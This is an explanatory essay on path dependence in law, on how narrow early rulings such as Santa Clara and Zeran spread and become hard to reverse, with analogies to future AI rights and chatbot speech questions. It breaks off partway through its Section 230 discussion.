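# How early narrow legal rulings on AI could lock in later governance outcomes

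## How a narrow ruling can spread and become hard to reverse

An *early decision* is a court ruling, statute or official interpretation that is among the first to set out how the law treats artificial intelligence (AI) on some point. Judges have had to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, whether a chatbot is a product, whether software can be an inventor, and when a company is responsible for what its software tells a customer. Some legislatures have passed laws on what an AI system may never be. Most early decisions deal with one dispute or one local worry, and the people who made them had little reason to think about anything else.

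Some narrow rulings have still had wide effects. American corporations, for instance, owe part of their constitutional standing to an 1886 railroad tax case. Scholars call a process *path-dependent* when early steps change which later steps are likely or feasible. *Precedent drift* occurs when a ruling comes to be used, over time, for questions it did not settle. *Lock-in* occurs when an early decision has become very hard to reverse, even if most people would now choose otherwise. How likely any of this is depends a good deal on ordinary legal rules and procedures, most of which long predate computers.

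### What binds, and whom

In common-law countries, such as the United States and England, a court's ruling ends the case and also becomes law for later cases, a practice called *stare decisis*. Only the *holding*, the part of the ruling that the court needed to decide the case, binds lower courts. A statement that the court did not need is a *dictum* (plural *dicta*), and it binds nobody. Suppose a court must decide whether a city may tax delivery robots, and the judge remarks that robots are not pedestrians. If the court did not need that remark to settle the tax question, it is a dictum, but lawyers will still quote it. If a later court then relies on it to decide a case about pavements, it becomes a holding, even though no court has heard a full argument on it.

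A court's level determines whom its rulings bind. In the US federal system, cases start in trial courts called district courts, go up to one of thirteen courts of appeals, and occasionally reach the Supreme Court. A district judge's ruling binds the parties and no other judge. A ruling by a panel of a court of appeals binds the district courts beneath it and, generally, later panels of the same court, unless the full court reconsiders the question. The Supreme Court's rulings on federal law bind everyone. Each state has a similar court hierarchy, and its highest court has final authority on state law, which covers most disputes about contracts, injuries and companies.

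Every other ruling, such as one from another state or from a trial court, is *persuasive authority*, which a court may follow but need not. Such rulings carry little weight on a settled question, but on a new one there may be nothing better to cite, so lawyers across the country can be citing one trial judge's opinion within months. Many first rulings on a new technology also come on a *motion to dismiss*, which is a request to end the case at the start. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Denying the motion does little more than let the case continue. But if the parties then settle, that preliminary opinion may be the only one on the question.

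Judges in civil-law systems, which cover most of continental Europe and Latin America, start from a code, and these systems do not adopt stare decisis (Fon and Parisi, *Judicial Precedents in Civil Law Systems*). A long run of consistent rulings carries weight with later judges, but a single early ruling carries much less. Some countries mix civil-law and common-law traditions. In Argentina, nineteenth-century reformers brought American constitutional reasoning into a country with a civil-law tradition, and the two have been in tension since (Knipprath, 2019, *Parallel Lines on the Road to Stare Decisis*). The limited weight of a single ruling suggests that in a civil-law country, the early AI decision to watch is more often a statute than a judgment.

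### Who can undo it

A Supreme Court ruling that interprets the Constitution is much harder to undo from outside the courts than one that interprets a statute. Only the Court itself or a constitutional amendment can change a constitutional ruling, and an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Congress can replace the Court's reading of a statute by passing an ordinary law, known as a *statutory override*. State legislatures can do the same with state courts' readings of state statutes and with rules that state judges have made.

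The Supreme Court is more willing to overrule itself on the Constitution, where hardly anyone else can repair a mistake, than on statutes, where it tends to leave mistakes to Congress. *Kimble et al. v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015) shows how far the Court will go in leaving a statutory mistake to Congress. In *Brulotte v. Thys Co.* (1964), the Court had held that a patent holder cannot collect royalties for use of an invention after the patent expires. Decades later, Stephen Kimble patented a Spider-Man-style toy that shoots foam string from the palm of the hand. To settle a lawsuit, Marvel bought the patent for about half a million dollars plus 3% of future sales, with no end date. Neither side knew of *Brulotte* at the time. When Marvel discovered it, the company asked a court to declare that the payments would stop when the patent expired.

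Marvel won at every level, though few of the judges seem to have liked the rule. The court of appeals called it "counterintuitive" but had no power to depart from it. The US Supreme Court kept the rule by six votes to three, even though the majority accepted most scholars' view that royalties after a patent expires often do not harm competition. The majority explained that overruling a precedent takes a "special justification" beyond the belief that it was wrongly decided. Congress had repeatedly amended the patent laws since 1964 without changing *Brulotte*, and had turned down bills in the 1980s that would have replaced it. The three dissenters answered that *Brulotte* was based on economic policy, since discredited, rather than on a reading of the statute, and so did not deserve this protection from being overruled.

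The dissenters had a point about where the rule came from. The majority's reasoning is also difficult to accept because a legislature may leave a rule alone without approving of it. It may be busy, or the people the rule hurts may be few and scattered. Any ordinary act of Congress could have reversed *Brulotte*, yet by 2015 the rule had lasted fifty-one years.

The force of precedent also varies with the statute. The Supreme Court treats "restraint of trade" in the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, as a phrase whose meaning can change, and it revises its rulings on the Act fairly freely as economic understanding improves. Judges may therefore find it easier to revisit an early reading of a loosely worded statute than of a precise one.

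### Three ways in which order matters

The usual starting point on this subject is Oona Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law*. Hathaway, a legal scholar then at Yale, borrowed three kinds of path dependence from economics, biology and rational choice theory, and found all three in the common law.

*Increasing returns* means that each decision of a certain type makes another like it more likely. A judge with a full docket saves effort by using a test that another judge has already written. Lawyers frame their arguments to fit the test, and businesses draft contracts around it. *Brulotte* may be an example. Marvel said that some companies left the end date out of their licences because they relied on *Brulotte* to supply one, while Kimble said that hardly any such licences existed. The justices admitted they did not know, but held that a reasonable possibility of reliance was one more reason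 to keep the rule. Sourgens (2016), in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, concludes from increasing returns that the first cases on an issue shape how courts approach it more than later ones do. The judges who write those first opinions cannot foresee most of the disputes in which later courts will use them.

*Evolutionary* path dependence concerns the pace of change. Hathaway describes long periods in which rules shift a little at a time, broken by short bursts of large change. American contract law had one such burst in the mid-twentieth century, when, as Sourgens recounts, courts moved from "let the buyer beware" towards a standard of fair dealing. Constitutional law has fewer such bursts. Even in a burst, lawmakers work from existing legal ideas. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence*, an essay on the US Federal Trade Commission, makes this point about technology. The commission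 polices privacy largely case by case, and the essay warns that this "closes down policy options". Its example is algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete models that a company built from data it should not have had. The remedy is new, but it can rest on an old theory of harm. Lee (2024), in *When Common Law Ages*, also finds growing inertia in two centuries of US judicial opinions.

*Sequencing* is the least intuitive of the three. In an invented example, three judges must choose a rule for injuries caused by a new machine. Under strict liability the maker always pays; under negligence it pays only if it was careless; under immunity it never pays. The first judge cares most about victims and prefers strict liability, then negligence, then immunity. The second is a moderate who prefers negligence, then immunity, then strict liability. The third wants a clear line above all and prefers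 immunity, then strict liability, then negligence.

| First case asks the judges to choose between | Winner | Next case sets that winner against | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict liability and negligence | strict liability | immunity | immunity |
| negligence and immunity | negligence | strict liability | strict liability |
| immunity and strict liability | immunity | negligence | negligence |

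No judge changes their mind, and every vote is two to one. When negligence has beaten immunity, for example, the first and third judges both prefer strict liability to negligence, so strict liability wins the next case. Whichever rule comes up last wins, because stare decisis keeps the rule that lost the first case from being reconsidered. Whoever controls the order of cases therefore has power over the result. Hathaway's example, as Sourgens reports, is the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that planned its lawsuits against segregation as a series. It spent years challenging segregation in graduate and law schools before it asked the Supreme Court, in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), to strike down separate schools for children. The NAACP was a *repeat player*, a party that is often in court on the same question and so litigates for favourable rules as well as for the single case.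 A large technology company is also a repeat player. It can settle the cases that look bad for it and appeal the ones that look good, which an injured customer with one lawsuit cannot do.

Scholars disagree about how to respond to path dependence. Hathaway suggests that courts consider relaxing stare decisis where they expect its drawbacks to be especially serious. Sourgens defends the slow pace of legal change because people can plan around predictable law and those affected by a rule have time to be heard. His defence works best where the existing rule is tolerable. It is less reassuring where the first rule came from a court that had barely seen the technology, although courts have also had the least time to build on such a rule.

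*Path Dependence and Legal Development* (Bell, 2013) argues that the scope for changing a rule depends on how far it is "embedded", meaning how many other parts of the law depend on it. Change is harder still when institutions have also grown up around the rule. The economic-history article *Path Dependence* describes a similar effect in railways, where a track gauge outlives every piece of equipment that uses it because each replacement has to fit the parts that remain. In *Kimble*, the majority worried that overruling *Brulotte*, which belonged to "a whole web of precedents", might unsettle other precedents. Bell's idea also gives a rough way to judge an early AI ruling, by counting what already depends on it, such as later holdings, statutes that borrow its definitions, insurance policies, contracts and product designs.

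### An urn, and why a court is not one

A Pólya urn, a simple model from probability, quantifies the advantage a ruling gains by coming early. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Red balls represent rulings that take one view of a new legal question, and blue balls represent rulings that take the other.

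Over many draws the share of red balls settles down, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and at the start every value is equally likely. Now suppose that the first draw is red. High long-run shares of red make that draw more likely than low ones do, in direct proportion, so the probability density of the long-run share *x*, which was flat, becomes 2*x*. The chance that red ends up in the majority is the area under that line between 1/2 and 1:

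1 − (1/2)² = 3/4

After three reds in a row, which happens one time in four, the density is 4*x*³ and red's chance of a long-run majority is 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 15/16. But if the urn already holds ten balls of each colour, one more red raises that chance only from 1/2 to about 0.59.

The order of the draws makes no difference to the urn, as Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence*, an essay on models of history. Three reds and then a blue leave the same balls in the urn as a blue and then three reds, and red's chance of a majority is 13/16 either way. An early draw has a large effect because the urn holds so few other balls at the time. Lawyers often have something stronger in mind, where the first ruling frames the question and later judges work inside that frame. Page models this with a second urn, in which each past draw keeps adding balls of its colour in growing numbers, so that the first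 draw accounts for about half of all the balls added and the second for about a quarter. Real case law probably lies between the two urns, closer to the second when the first opinion supplies a test that everyone then uses.

Unlike draws from an urn, court rulings come with reasons, which later judges can reject. One careful appellate opinion may count for more than a dozen hurried ones. A judge can also *distinguish* an earlier case by finding a difference in the facts that makes its holding inapplicable, and repeated distinguishing can leave little of the old rule. A court with the authority can overrule the case, which is like emptying the urn. Page accordingly describes stare decisis as a bias towards early decisions, well short of a guarantee.

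The practice of giving reasons for rulings offers limited protection. Gillette (2000), in *The Path Dependence of the Law*, observes that a judge who sees nothing new in a case has less need to justify the result, and so may never notice that conditions have changed. Gillette was writing about the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described precedent drift when he complained that lawyers first misunderstand an old rule and then give it "a new and broader scope".

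Losing parties also react. In a variant of the urn that Page calls the Balancing Process, each draw adds a ball of the *opposite* colour, and the shares always return to half and half. A ruling that alarms enough voters or companies can work like that, by provoking an override. Page also draws on a theorem that casts doubt on loose claims of lock-in. If a system has a finite number of possible states, the rules for moving between them stay fixed, and some route leads from every state to every other, then its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it began. The power to overrule seems to provide such a route. Lock-in could still occur in two ways, both of which Page allows for. The wait may be so long that the prediction is useless, or the rules for moving between states may change, as they would if a ruling helped to create an industry that then lobbied to keep the ruling. It therefore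 makes sense to define lock-in by how hard a ruling is to reverse, since very little in law is impossible to reverse.

### Spread, durability and cause

People who warn about early rulings often combine three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a ruling *spreads*, because other courts adopt it or lawyers apply it to new kinds of questions. The second is that it *lasts* despite attempts to undo it. The third is that it *causes* the later outcome, so a different first ruling would have led to a different outcome.

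*Brulotte* has lasted a long time but spread little. Courts extended it from hop-picking machines to toys, and from licences to the outright sale of a patent, but it remained a rule about patent royalties. Its effects are unclear. Companies can often get round it, for example by spreading payments for use during the patent term over later years, or by charging separately for a trade secret. The US Supreme Court saw no empirical evidence that it had reduced innovation. Other rulings spread widely but don't last, as when dozens of trial courts copy an opinion and a higher court then rejects that whole line of decisions.

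Causation is by far the hardest to show. Page gives the example of early motor cars. Petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns, since each became cheaper and more convenient as more people used it, and electric cars at first outsold petrol ones. But America was mostly rural, and drivers could carry petrol in a can. Page thinks petrol would have won almost every time if history were rerun, so the early sales had little effect on the outcome. Westward expansion in the United States may have been similar. The California gold strike affected which regions were settled first, but settlers would probably have reached the Pacific without it.

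Judges may cite a ruling for a century because it was the nearest support for a result that money, politics or convenience would have produced anyway. Citation counts would look the same whether or not the ruling caused the result. Better evidence comes from places where the first court ruled the other way, or from whether people changed their behavior after a legislature overturned the ruling.

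## Corporate personhood, from a railroad tax case to Citizens United

A *legal person* is an entity, human or not, that can hold some legal rights or duties in its own name. *Corporate personhood* is the treatment of corporations as legal persons. *Corporate Personhood and Limited Sovereignty* (Pollman, 2021) separates three questions that the phrase combines. The first is whether a corporation can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It can, and could before the United States existed. The second is whether the word "person" in a given statute includes corporations, which depends on the statute. The third and hardest is what rights a corporation has under the US Constitution, whose text never mentions corporations.

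Much of the argument is about the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868, mainly to protect people freed from slavery. It forbids states to deprive any "person" of life, liberty or property without due process of law, or to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws". By 1892 the Supreme Court considered it settled that corporations were persons under the amendment. According to a popular story, a court reporter caused this by misdescribing a case about railroad fences.

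### The fences

California's constitution of 1879 divided the tax on mortgaged property between borrower and lender. The owner of a $10,000 farm with a $4,000 mortgage paid tax on $6,000, and the lender paid on the other $4,000. Railroads and other "quasi-public" corporations got no deduction and owed tax on the full value. That was expensive for the Southern Pacific Railroad, which had a mortgage of about $32.5 million on its line, equipment and land. The company refused to pay, and Santa Clara County sued it for $13,366.53 in taxes for 1882, plus a penalty, interest and lawyers' fees.

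The Southern Pacific raised half a dozen defences. The most ambitious was that the mortgage rule denied it the equal protection of the laws. The federal Circuit Court in California agreed in 1883, in *County of Santa Clara v. Southern Pac. R. Co.* Justice Stephen Field wrote one of the opinions, since Supreme Court justices then also sat in lower courts.

A much narrower defence concerned fences. Under California law, a state board valued the "franchise, roadway, roadbed, rails, and rolling-stock" of any railroad that ran through more than one county, and county officials valued the railroad's other property. The board had knowingly included the fences along the line in its valuation of the roadway.

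The U.S. Supreme Court ruled only on the fences in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* (1886). Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote for a unanimous Court that California's code classed fences as "improvements" to land, which the counties were supposed to value. The Court could not subtract the fences and enforce the rest of the tax, because the trial record included the board's value for them, $300 a mile, but not how many miles it had counted. The whole assessment therefore failed, and the county collected nothing. In Fresno County, whose claims the Court decided in the same opinion, the board had valued the railroad at $16,500 a mile in 1881, so fences made up only about 2% of the total.

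Harlan wrote that the Court should not decide constitutional questions of this kind unless a case required it, and this one did not. *Santa Clara* settled which official may assess a fence. In 1888 the Supreme Court used it in a similar dispute over who could assess a railroad's steamers.

The case is remembered for something Chief Justice Morrison Waite said in January 1886, before the lawyers began their arguments. He announced that the justices did not want to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations: "We are all of opinion that it does." He was speaking only about who could invoke the clause. Whether California had violated it remained open, and the lawyers spent most of their argument on whether the tax was constitutional. Harlan's opinion does not mention Waite's remark, so the remark is not even dictum, which has to appear in a ruling.

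J. C. Bancroft Davis, the reporter who prepared the Court's decisions for publication, had once been president of a railway company. On 26 May, sixteen days after the decision, he wrote to Waite to check his note of the remark. Waite replied that the note was accurate enough and left it to Davis whether to print anything, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decision". Davis printed the remark. He also put the point at the top of his headnote, the reporter's summary that comes before an opinion, as though the Court had ruled that the companies were persons under the amendment. In his account of the case a little further down, he wrote that the Court "passed by" the constitutional questions. A headnote has no legal force, but it is often the first thing a lawyer reads.

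### From a remark to a line of precedent

Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court addressed the point in an actual opinion, *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining and Milling Company v. Pennsylvania* (1888). A Colorado mining company kept an office in Philadelphia, and Pennsylvania charged it a $250 licence fee plus a $125 penalty for not paying. Field wrote for the Court that he saw "no doubt" that the word "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment covered a private corporation, because corporations are "merely associations of individuals united for a special purpose". He did not cite *Santa Clara*. The company lost anyway, because a state could set terms for letting in another state's corporation. Since it would have lost whether or not it was a person, even Field's statement may strictly be a dictum.

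In *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway Company v. Beckwith* (1889), a railroad objected to a law that made it pay double for damage to livestock. Field again wrote the opinion and again agreed that corporations were persons, but this time he added that the Supreme Court had "so held" in *Santa Clara*. He knew it had not, because on the day of *Santa Clara* he had written separately in a companion case to regret that his colleagues would not decide the question. The published summary of *Beckwith* lists *Santa Clara* and *Pembina* as precedents that the Court "followed", and it extends the point from equal protection to the taking of property. By 1892, the summary of *Charlotte, Columbia and Augusta Railroad Company v. Gibbes* reported that the Court had "again decided" that private corporations are persons.

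The railroad lost in *Beckwith*. The railroads in *Gibbes* objected to paying the costs of the state commission that regulated them, and they also lost. These outcomes may help explain why the doctrine met so little resistance, since a state that has just won its case has no reason to complain about a sentence in the opinion. In six years, a remark from the bench had become a line of precedent, and the Court had given roughly one sentence of reasons for it.

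*We the Corporations* (Winkler, 2018) reports that between 1868 and 1912 the Supreme Court decided 28 Fourteenth Amendment cases on the rights of African Americans and 312 on the rights of corporations. *The Long March of the Corporate Rights Movement*, a review of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives the total number of Fourteenth Amendment cases as 604, so about 52% concerned corporations and just under 5% concerned African Americans.

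Winkler, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, took the count from a scholar who had tried to identify every such case up to 1912. This was almost certainly Charles Wallace Collins, a Library of Congress employee who wrote *The Fourteenth Amendment and the States* (1912). *The Fourteenth Amendment and the Negro Race Question* (Collins, 1911) described how little the amendment did for Black Americans, who had to look to their own states for protection.

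Justice Hugo Black cited Collins's book in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut General Life Insurance Co. v. Johnson* (1938). He wrote that less than half of one per cent of the cases in the Fourteenth Amendment's first fifty years invoked it to protect Black people. But Collins counted 28 such cases out of 604, a share more than nine times as large, and his 1912 book could cover only the amendment's first forty-four years. Black's other figure, that more than half the cases concerned corporations, does match Collins's count.

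These figures count cases regardless of outcome, although the Los Angeles Review of Books adds that corporations won most of theirs while most of the African American litigants lost. Winkler recounts that in the same decades the Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) and struck down minimum-wage laws and a rule on the weight of loaves of bread. None of this shows that a headnote was responsible, since companies could afford appeals and states were passing many laws that cost them money.

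### Did the headnote cause it?

History News Network's *'Corporations Are People' Is Built on an Incredible 19th-Century Lie*, a summary of the popular story, calls it "bizarre—even farcical". An earlier, similar case certainly involved dishonesty. In 1882 the Southern Pacific's dispute with San Mateo County came before the Supreme Court, after the railroad won in the lower court. The railroad's lawyer, Roscoe Conkling, was a former congressman who had served on the committee that drafted the Fourteenth Amendment. He told the justices that the committee had changed "citizens" to "person" to cover corporations, and he produced an unpublished journal of its meetings as proof. The historian Howard Jay Graham later studied the journal and found that the committee had made no such change. The company settled that case before the Court ruled, but as a repeat player it had *Santa Clara* ready with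 the same question.

It is much less clear that the headnote changed the outcome. Waite confirmed that Davis had recorded the remark correctly, and no justice is known to have disagreed with it. Stanford Law School's *Karlans Court Me Inc* says the opinion did not discuss the point because the justices had no doubts about it. Field, who wrote *Pembina*, had already ruled for the railroads on this point in two lower-court cases. He would probably have written much the same sentence in 1888 without the headnote.

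In 1871 William Woods, then a circuit judge, had ruled the other way, holding that an insurance company was not a "person" under the equal protection clause, as Justice William O. Douglas recalled in *Wheeling Steel Corp. v. Glander* (1949). Woods thought the amendment's history was too fresh in everyone's mind to need retelling. By 1886 he was on the Supreme Court, one of the justices Waite spoke for when he said "we are all of opinion". It's not known what changed his mind. Although his ruling came early, it bound no other court and did not last.

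Europe had no *Santa Clara*, yet the European Court of Justice routinely refers to the fundamental rights of companies without controversy, as Gindis and Singer (2021) point out in *The Corporate Baby in the Bathwater*. European law differs in too many ways for this comparison to prove much, but it suggests that legal systems can arrive at corporate rights without anything like the court reporter's headnote in *Santa Clara*.

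American corporations also had constitutional rights long before 1886. In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), Georgia taxed a branch of the Bank, tax collector Peter Deveaux seized the money, and the Bank sued in federal court to get it back. The Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes "between Citizens of different states". Chief Justice John Marshall conceded that a corporation was "certainly not a citizen", but he treated the suit as one brought by the Bank's members, who were citizens, and let it proceed. Ten years later, in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, the Court stopped New Hampshire from taking control of the college by rewriting its charter, because the charter counted as a contract and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts.

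So corporations would probably have won protection under the amendment without the headnote. C. Peter Magrath, the Waite biographer who found the letters, gave it more weight. He thought that without the headnote, *Santa Clara* would have disappeared among thousands of dull tax cases. Even if he was right about the case, the doctrine might still have taken hold. According to The New Republic's *The 200-Year Legal Struggle That Led to Citizens United*, Winkler attributes corporations' success to a long campaign by businesses that could hire skilled lawyers, choose promising test cases and wait.

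The headnote may have mattered more because it spared the Court an explanation. If the justices had heard full argument in 1886, they would have had to say why a corporation counted as a person and for what purposes, and they might have confined the answer to property. According to Winkler's article *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations*, no opinion of the Court has explained why the amendment covers corporations. A rule is hard to limit when no stated reasons show where it should stop applying.

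### Rights borrowed from members

According to Winkler's article, the Supreme Court has usually extended rights to corporations by treating them as groups of people and protecting those people's rights. When the Court has taken personhood seriously and treated the corporation as an entity separate from its members, it has usually given the corporation fewer rights. Winkler therefore argues that protesters against corporate rights have the wrong target when their signs say that corporations are not people.

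| Case | Right claimed | How the Court saw the corporation | Did the corporation have the right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deveaux* (1809) | to sue in federal court | its members | yes |
| *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839) | a citizen's right to do business in other states | a separate legal person | no |
| *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) | freedom from unreasonable searches | an association of individuals | yes |
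| *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) | refusal to incriminate itself | a creature of the state | no |
| *Berea College v. Kentucky* (1908) | to teach Black and white students together | a creature of the state | no |
| *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) | freedom of association | its members | yes |
| *Bellotti* (1978) | political speech | beside the point | yes |
| *Citizens United* (2010) | spending on election advertisements | an association of citizens | yes |
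| *Hobby Lobby* (2014) | religious exercise, under a statute | its owners | yes |

The losing side in *Deveaux* also fits this pattern. The tax collector's lawyer insisted on corporate personhood, arguing that the Bank was separate from its members and could not claim their citizenship. The banks in *Bank of Augusta* also tried to claim their members' citizenship, and Chief Justice Roger Taney refused. He reasoned that shareholders do not have to pay their company's debts because the law treats the company as separate from them, so they could not ignore that separation when they wanted a citizen's rights.

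The legal historian Morton Horwitz reads *Santa Clara* this way. He argues that lawyers of the period thought of a corporation as something like a partnership, and denies that the case was a dramatic instance of judges turning a corporation into a person. Field's lower-court opinions support him. In them, Field looked past the company's name "to the individuals composing the union", whose property the tax would reduce.

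The Court relied on both views in *Hale v. Henkel*. Theodore Roosevelt's government was trying to break up the tobacco trust, and a grand jury demanded testimony and papers from company officers. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment protected the company from unreasonable searches, since people who organise as a corporation do not give up their protections. It also held that the company had no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, because the state had created it and given it special privileges, and could ask how it was using them.

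Seventy-two years later, *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* added protection for corporate political speech. Massachusetts had barred corporations from spending money on certain referendum campaigns. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for a five-to-four majority, asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect, rather than whether corporations have free speech rights. He found that it did, because voters could benefit from hearing the speech whoever the speaker was.

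*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* extended this from referendums to elections for office. In a five-to-four decision, the Court struck down a federal ban on corporations using their general funds for election advertisements in the weeks before a vote. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion calls corporations "associations of citizens", never persons, and repeats Powell's point that the value of political speech does not depend on its source. *A Capitalist Joker* describes Justice John Paul Stevens's dissent, which set out at length how corporations differ from individuals.

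In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores*, a chain of craft shops objected on religious grounds to covering birth control in its employees' health insurance. The Court decided the case under a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which protects a "person's" exercise of religion. The Dictionary Act defines "person" to include corporations unless the context suggests otherwise. Personhood mattered only because it allowed the company to bring a claim under the statute. The Court explained that the purpose of giving rights to a corporation is to protect the people behind it, in this case the Green family, who owned the shops. As Winkler points out, the Greens would surely have insisted that they and the company were separate if a customer had slipped in the shop and sued.

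Winkler's pattern is real, but it has limits as an explanation. *Hale* suggests that judges may choose the description that suits the result they want. In *Bellotti*, the Court relied on neither description. In *Pembina*, it called the company an association of individuals but still ruled against the company.

### Where the expansion stopped

Corporations have never gained all the constitutional rights that people have. They are not "citizens" under the clause that entitles citizens of each state to the privileges of citizens in the others, and they cannot invoke the right against self-incrimination. Other limits did not last. In the early twentieth century the Court held that the "liberty" in the Fourteenth Amendment belonged only to natural persons, but in 1958 it relied on that liberty to protect the NAACP, a corporation, from having to give Alabama its membership list.

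Some of the clearest limits on corporate personhood have come from cases about statutes. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), AT&T tried to prevent the public release of documents from a government investigation. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement records if releasing them would invade "personal privacy". AT&T argued that since the law's definition of "person" included corporations, "personal" must include them too. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because in ordinary English "personal" refers to human beings. Three years later, *Hobby Lobby* also started from a statutory definition of "person", but the Court ruled for the company. The outcomes differed because of the surrounding words and the purpose of each law, so a statutory definition is a weaker guide than it looks.

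Pollman sees a common flaw in the constitutional cases, which is that the Court reasons from the rights of a corporation's members without saying which of those rights pass to the corporation. In the nineteenth century, corporations mostly won rights they needed in order to function, such as protection for their property and contracts and access to federal courts. Reasoning from members' rights has no such limit, because some shareholder holds almost any right that a human being holds.

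### Attempts to reverse it

The most direct attack on corporate personhood from inside the Court came in a 1938 dissent by Justice Black. The majority had found that California violated the Fourteenth Amendment by taxing a Connecticut insurance company on premiums it received in Connecticut. Black did not believe that the word "person" in the amendment included corporations at all, and he wanted to overrule every decision that said it did.

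Black's textual argument is strong. The amendment opens with persons "born or naturalized in the United States", which no corporation can be. It allots representatives to states by counting "persons", and that count does not include companies. On the Court's own reading, the clause on "life, liberty or property" protected all three for human beings but only property for corporations. Black added that nobody had told the voters of the 1860s that the amendment would shield companies from state governments. The usual answer is that lawyers had called corporations "artificial persons" since at least the eighteenth century, so the drafters could expect courts to give "person" its legal meaning.

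No other justice joined Black. But in February 1938 Douglas, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote to congratulate him on "a perfectly swell job". Douglas joined the Court the following year.

In 1949 Douglas and Black tried again, in *Wheeling Steel*. Ohio taxed money owed to out-of-state companies but exempted the same kind of debt when it was owed to Ohio companies. The Court struck the tax down as unequal treatment. Douglas, joined by Black, dissented, arguing that *Santa Clara* was wrong and that the Court had never given any "history, logic, or reason" for it.

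Justice Robert Jackson, who had written the Court's opinion, took the unusual step of adding a note under his own name to explain why the Court had assumed, without discussion, that corporations could claim equal protection. He wrote that neither Ohio nor the lower courts had questioned this, and that the Supreme Court had consistently held it since 1886, citing *Santa Clara*. He also reminded the dissenters that they had themselves voted to protect corporations under the amendment, including a newspaper publisher, the Times-Mirror Company.

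The newspaper example shows how much a reversal would have disrupted by then. Most large publishers are corporations, and so are many universities, churches and charities. The rule had become what Bell calls embedded, meaning that other parts of the law rested on it. A comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, *Constitutional Law-Corporations-Artificial "Persons" and the Fourteenth Amendment* (1950), called Douglas's dissent worth more than passing notice, but reported that students of constitutional law considered the question "well settled".

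Since *Citizens United*, opponents of the ruling have tried to amend the Constitution. The proposed We the People Amendment would declare that constitutional rights are "the rights of natural persons only" and leave the privileges of artificial entities to ordinary legislation. Gindis and Singer reported in 2021 that 74 members of the House of Representatives sponsored it and that 22 states and more than 800 local governments had passed resolutions in support. The amendment would need 290 votes in the full House and ratification by 38 states.

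The proposed amendment's wording would reach the members'-rights cases as well as anything that rests on personhood. Gindis and Singer object that it is too broad, because it is aimed at big business but would also affect trade unions, universities and hospitals. In *NAACP v. Alabama*, for example, Alabama's lawyers argued that a corporation, as an artificial entity, has fewer rights than a human being, and the amendment would have made their case much stronger. *Hobby Lobby*, by contrast, rests on a statute, so Congress could reverse it with an ordinary law.

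### What carries over to AI

People who want rights for AI systems are likely to cite this history. Quartz reports that Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, expects a court to face a claim for AI rights one day. She expects the claimants to point to corporations, which exist only on paper and already have more rights than any AI.

A serious weakness of the analogy is that corporations gained most of their rights by pointing to the people behind them, while an AI system has no members whose rights it could claim. If a legislature made an AI system a legal person so that it could hold money and pay for damage it caused, a court that followed *Bank of Augusta* would hold that the system had only the rights the statute gave it. Winkler's cases suggest that separate personhood, by itself, would be more likely to limit the system's constitutional claims than to expand them. A digital copy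 of a human mind might be an exception if the law regarded it as a continuation of someone who already had rights.

For anyone concerned with the welfare of AI systems, animal law may be a closer precedent, since it protects creatures with interests of their own, but so far it is not an encouraging one. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, had no right to be released to a sanctuary.

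AI companies differ because they do have members. A company can argue that a law about what its model may say restricts the speech of the company, and so of the people who own and run it. The model would need no legal status for this argument. Some AI companies have begun to make speech claims of their own. Quartz calls the move from a company's rights to its product's output "a short step". The step is open to dispute, because the people at a company decide to run an election advertisement and know its contents, while nobody at an AI company reads most of what its chatbot writes. The theory would be harder to defend if a company run by AI agents had no human members.

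Of these precedents, *Bellotti* fits the no-members objection least well. Powell protected speech for the sake of its listeners and set aside the question of who was speaking. A court that took the same approach to a chatbot would not have to find any members behind it or decide what kind of thing it is.

The way the doctrine became settled may carry over to AI more easily than its content. Between 1886 and 1949 the Court kept relying on a point it had never heard fully argued, partly because states defending their tax laws did not contest it. Lawyers defending a state's AI law today might similarly concede that a chatbot's answers are speech, because they expect to win on other grounds, and a later court could then cite the case as though it had decided the question.

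## Immunity for online platforms after Zeran v. AOL

Americans can rarely sue a website over something one of its users posted. The main reason is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, particularly as a federal appeals court interpreted it a year later in *Zeran v. America Online*. *Zeran* was a reasoned holding, unlike the remark about corporations in *Santa Clara*. It bound courts in only five states, but judges across the country soon adopted it and applied it to harms that had little to do with the original dispute.

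### The law before Zeran

Section 230 was itself a reaction to an early ruling, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). In defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for a libel it prints, much as the author is, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was selling. In 1991 a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe, an online service that did not review its users' posts, as a distributor. In *Stratton Oakmont*, a New York state judge treated a rival service, Prodigy, as a publisher, partly because it removed some offensive posts, which meant that a service could increase its liability by moderating.

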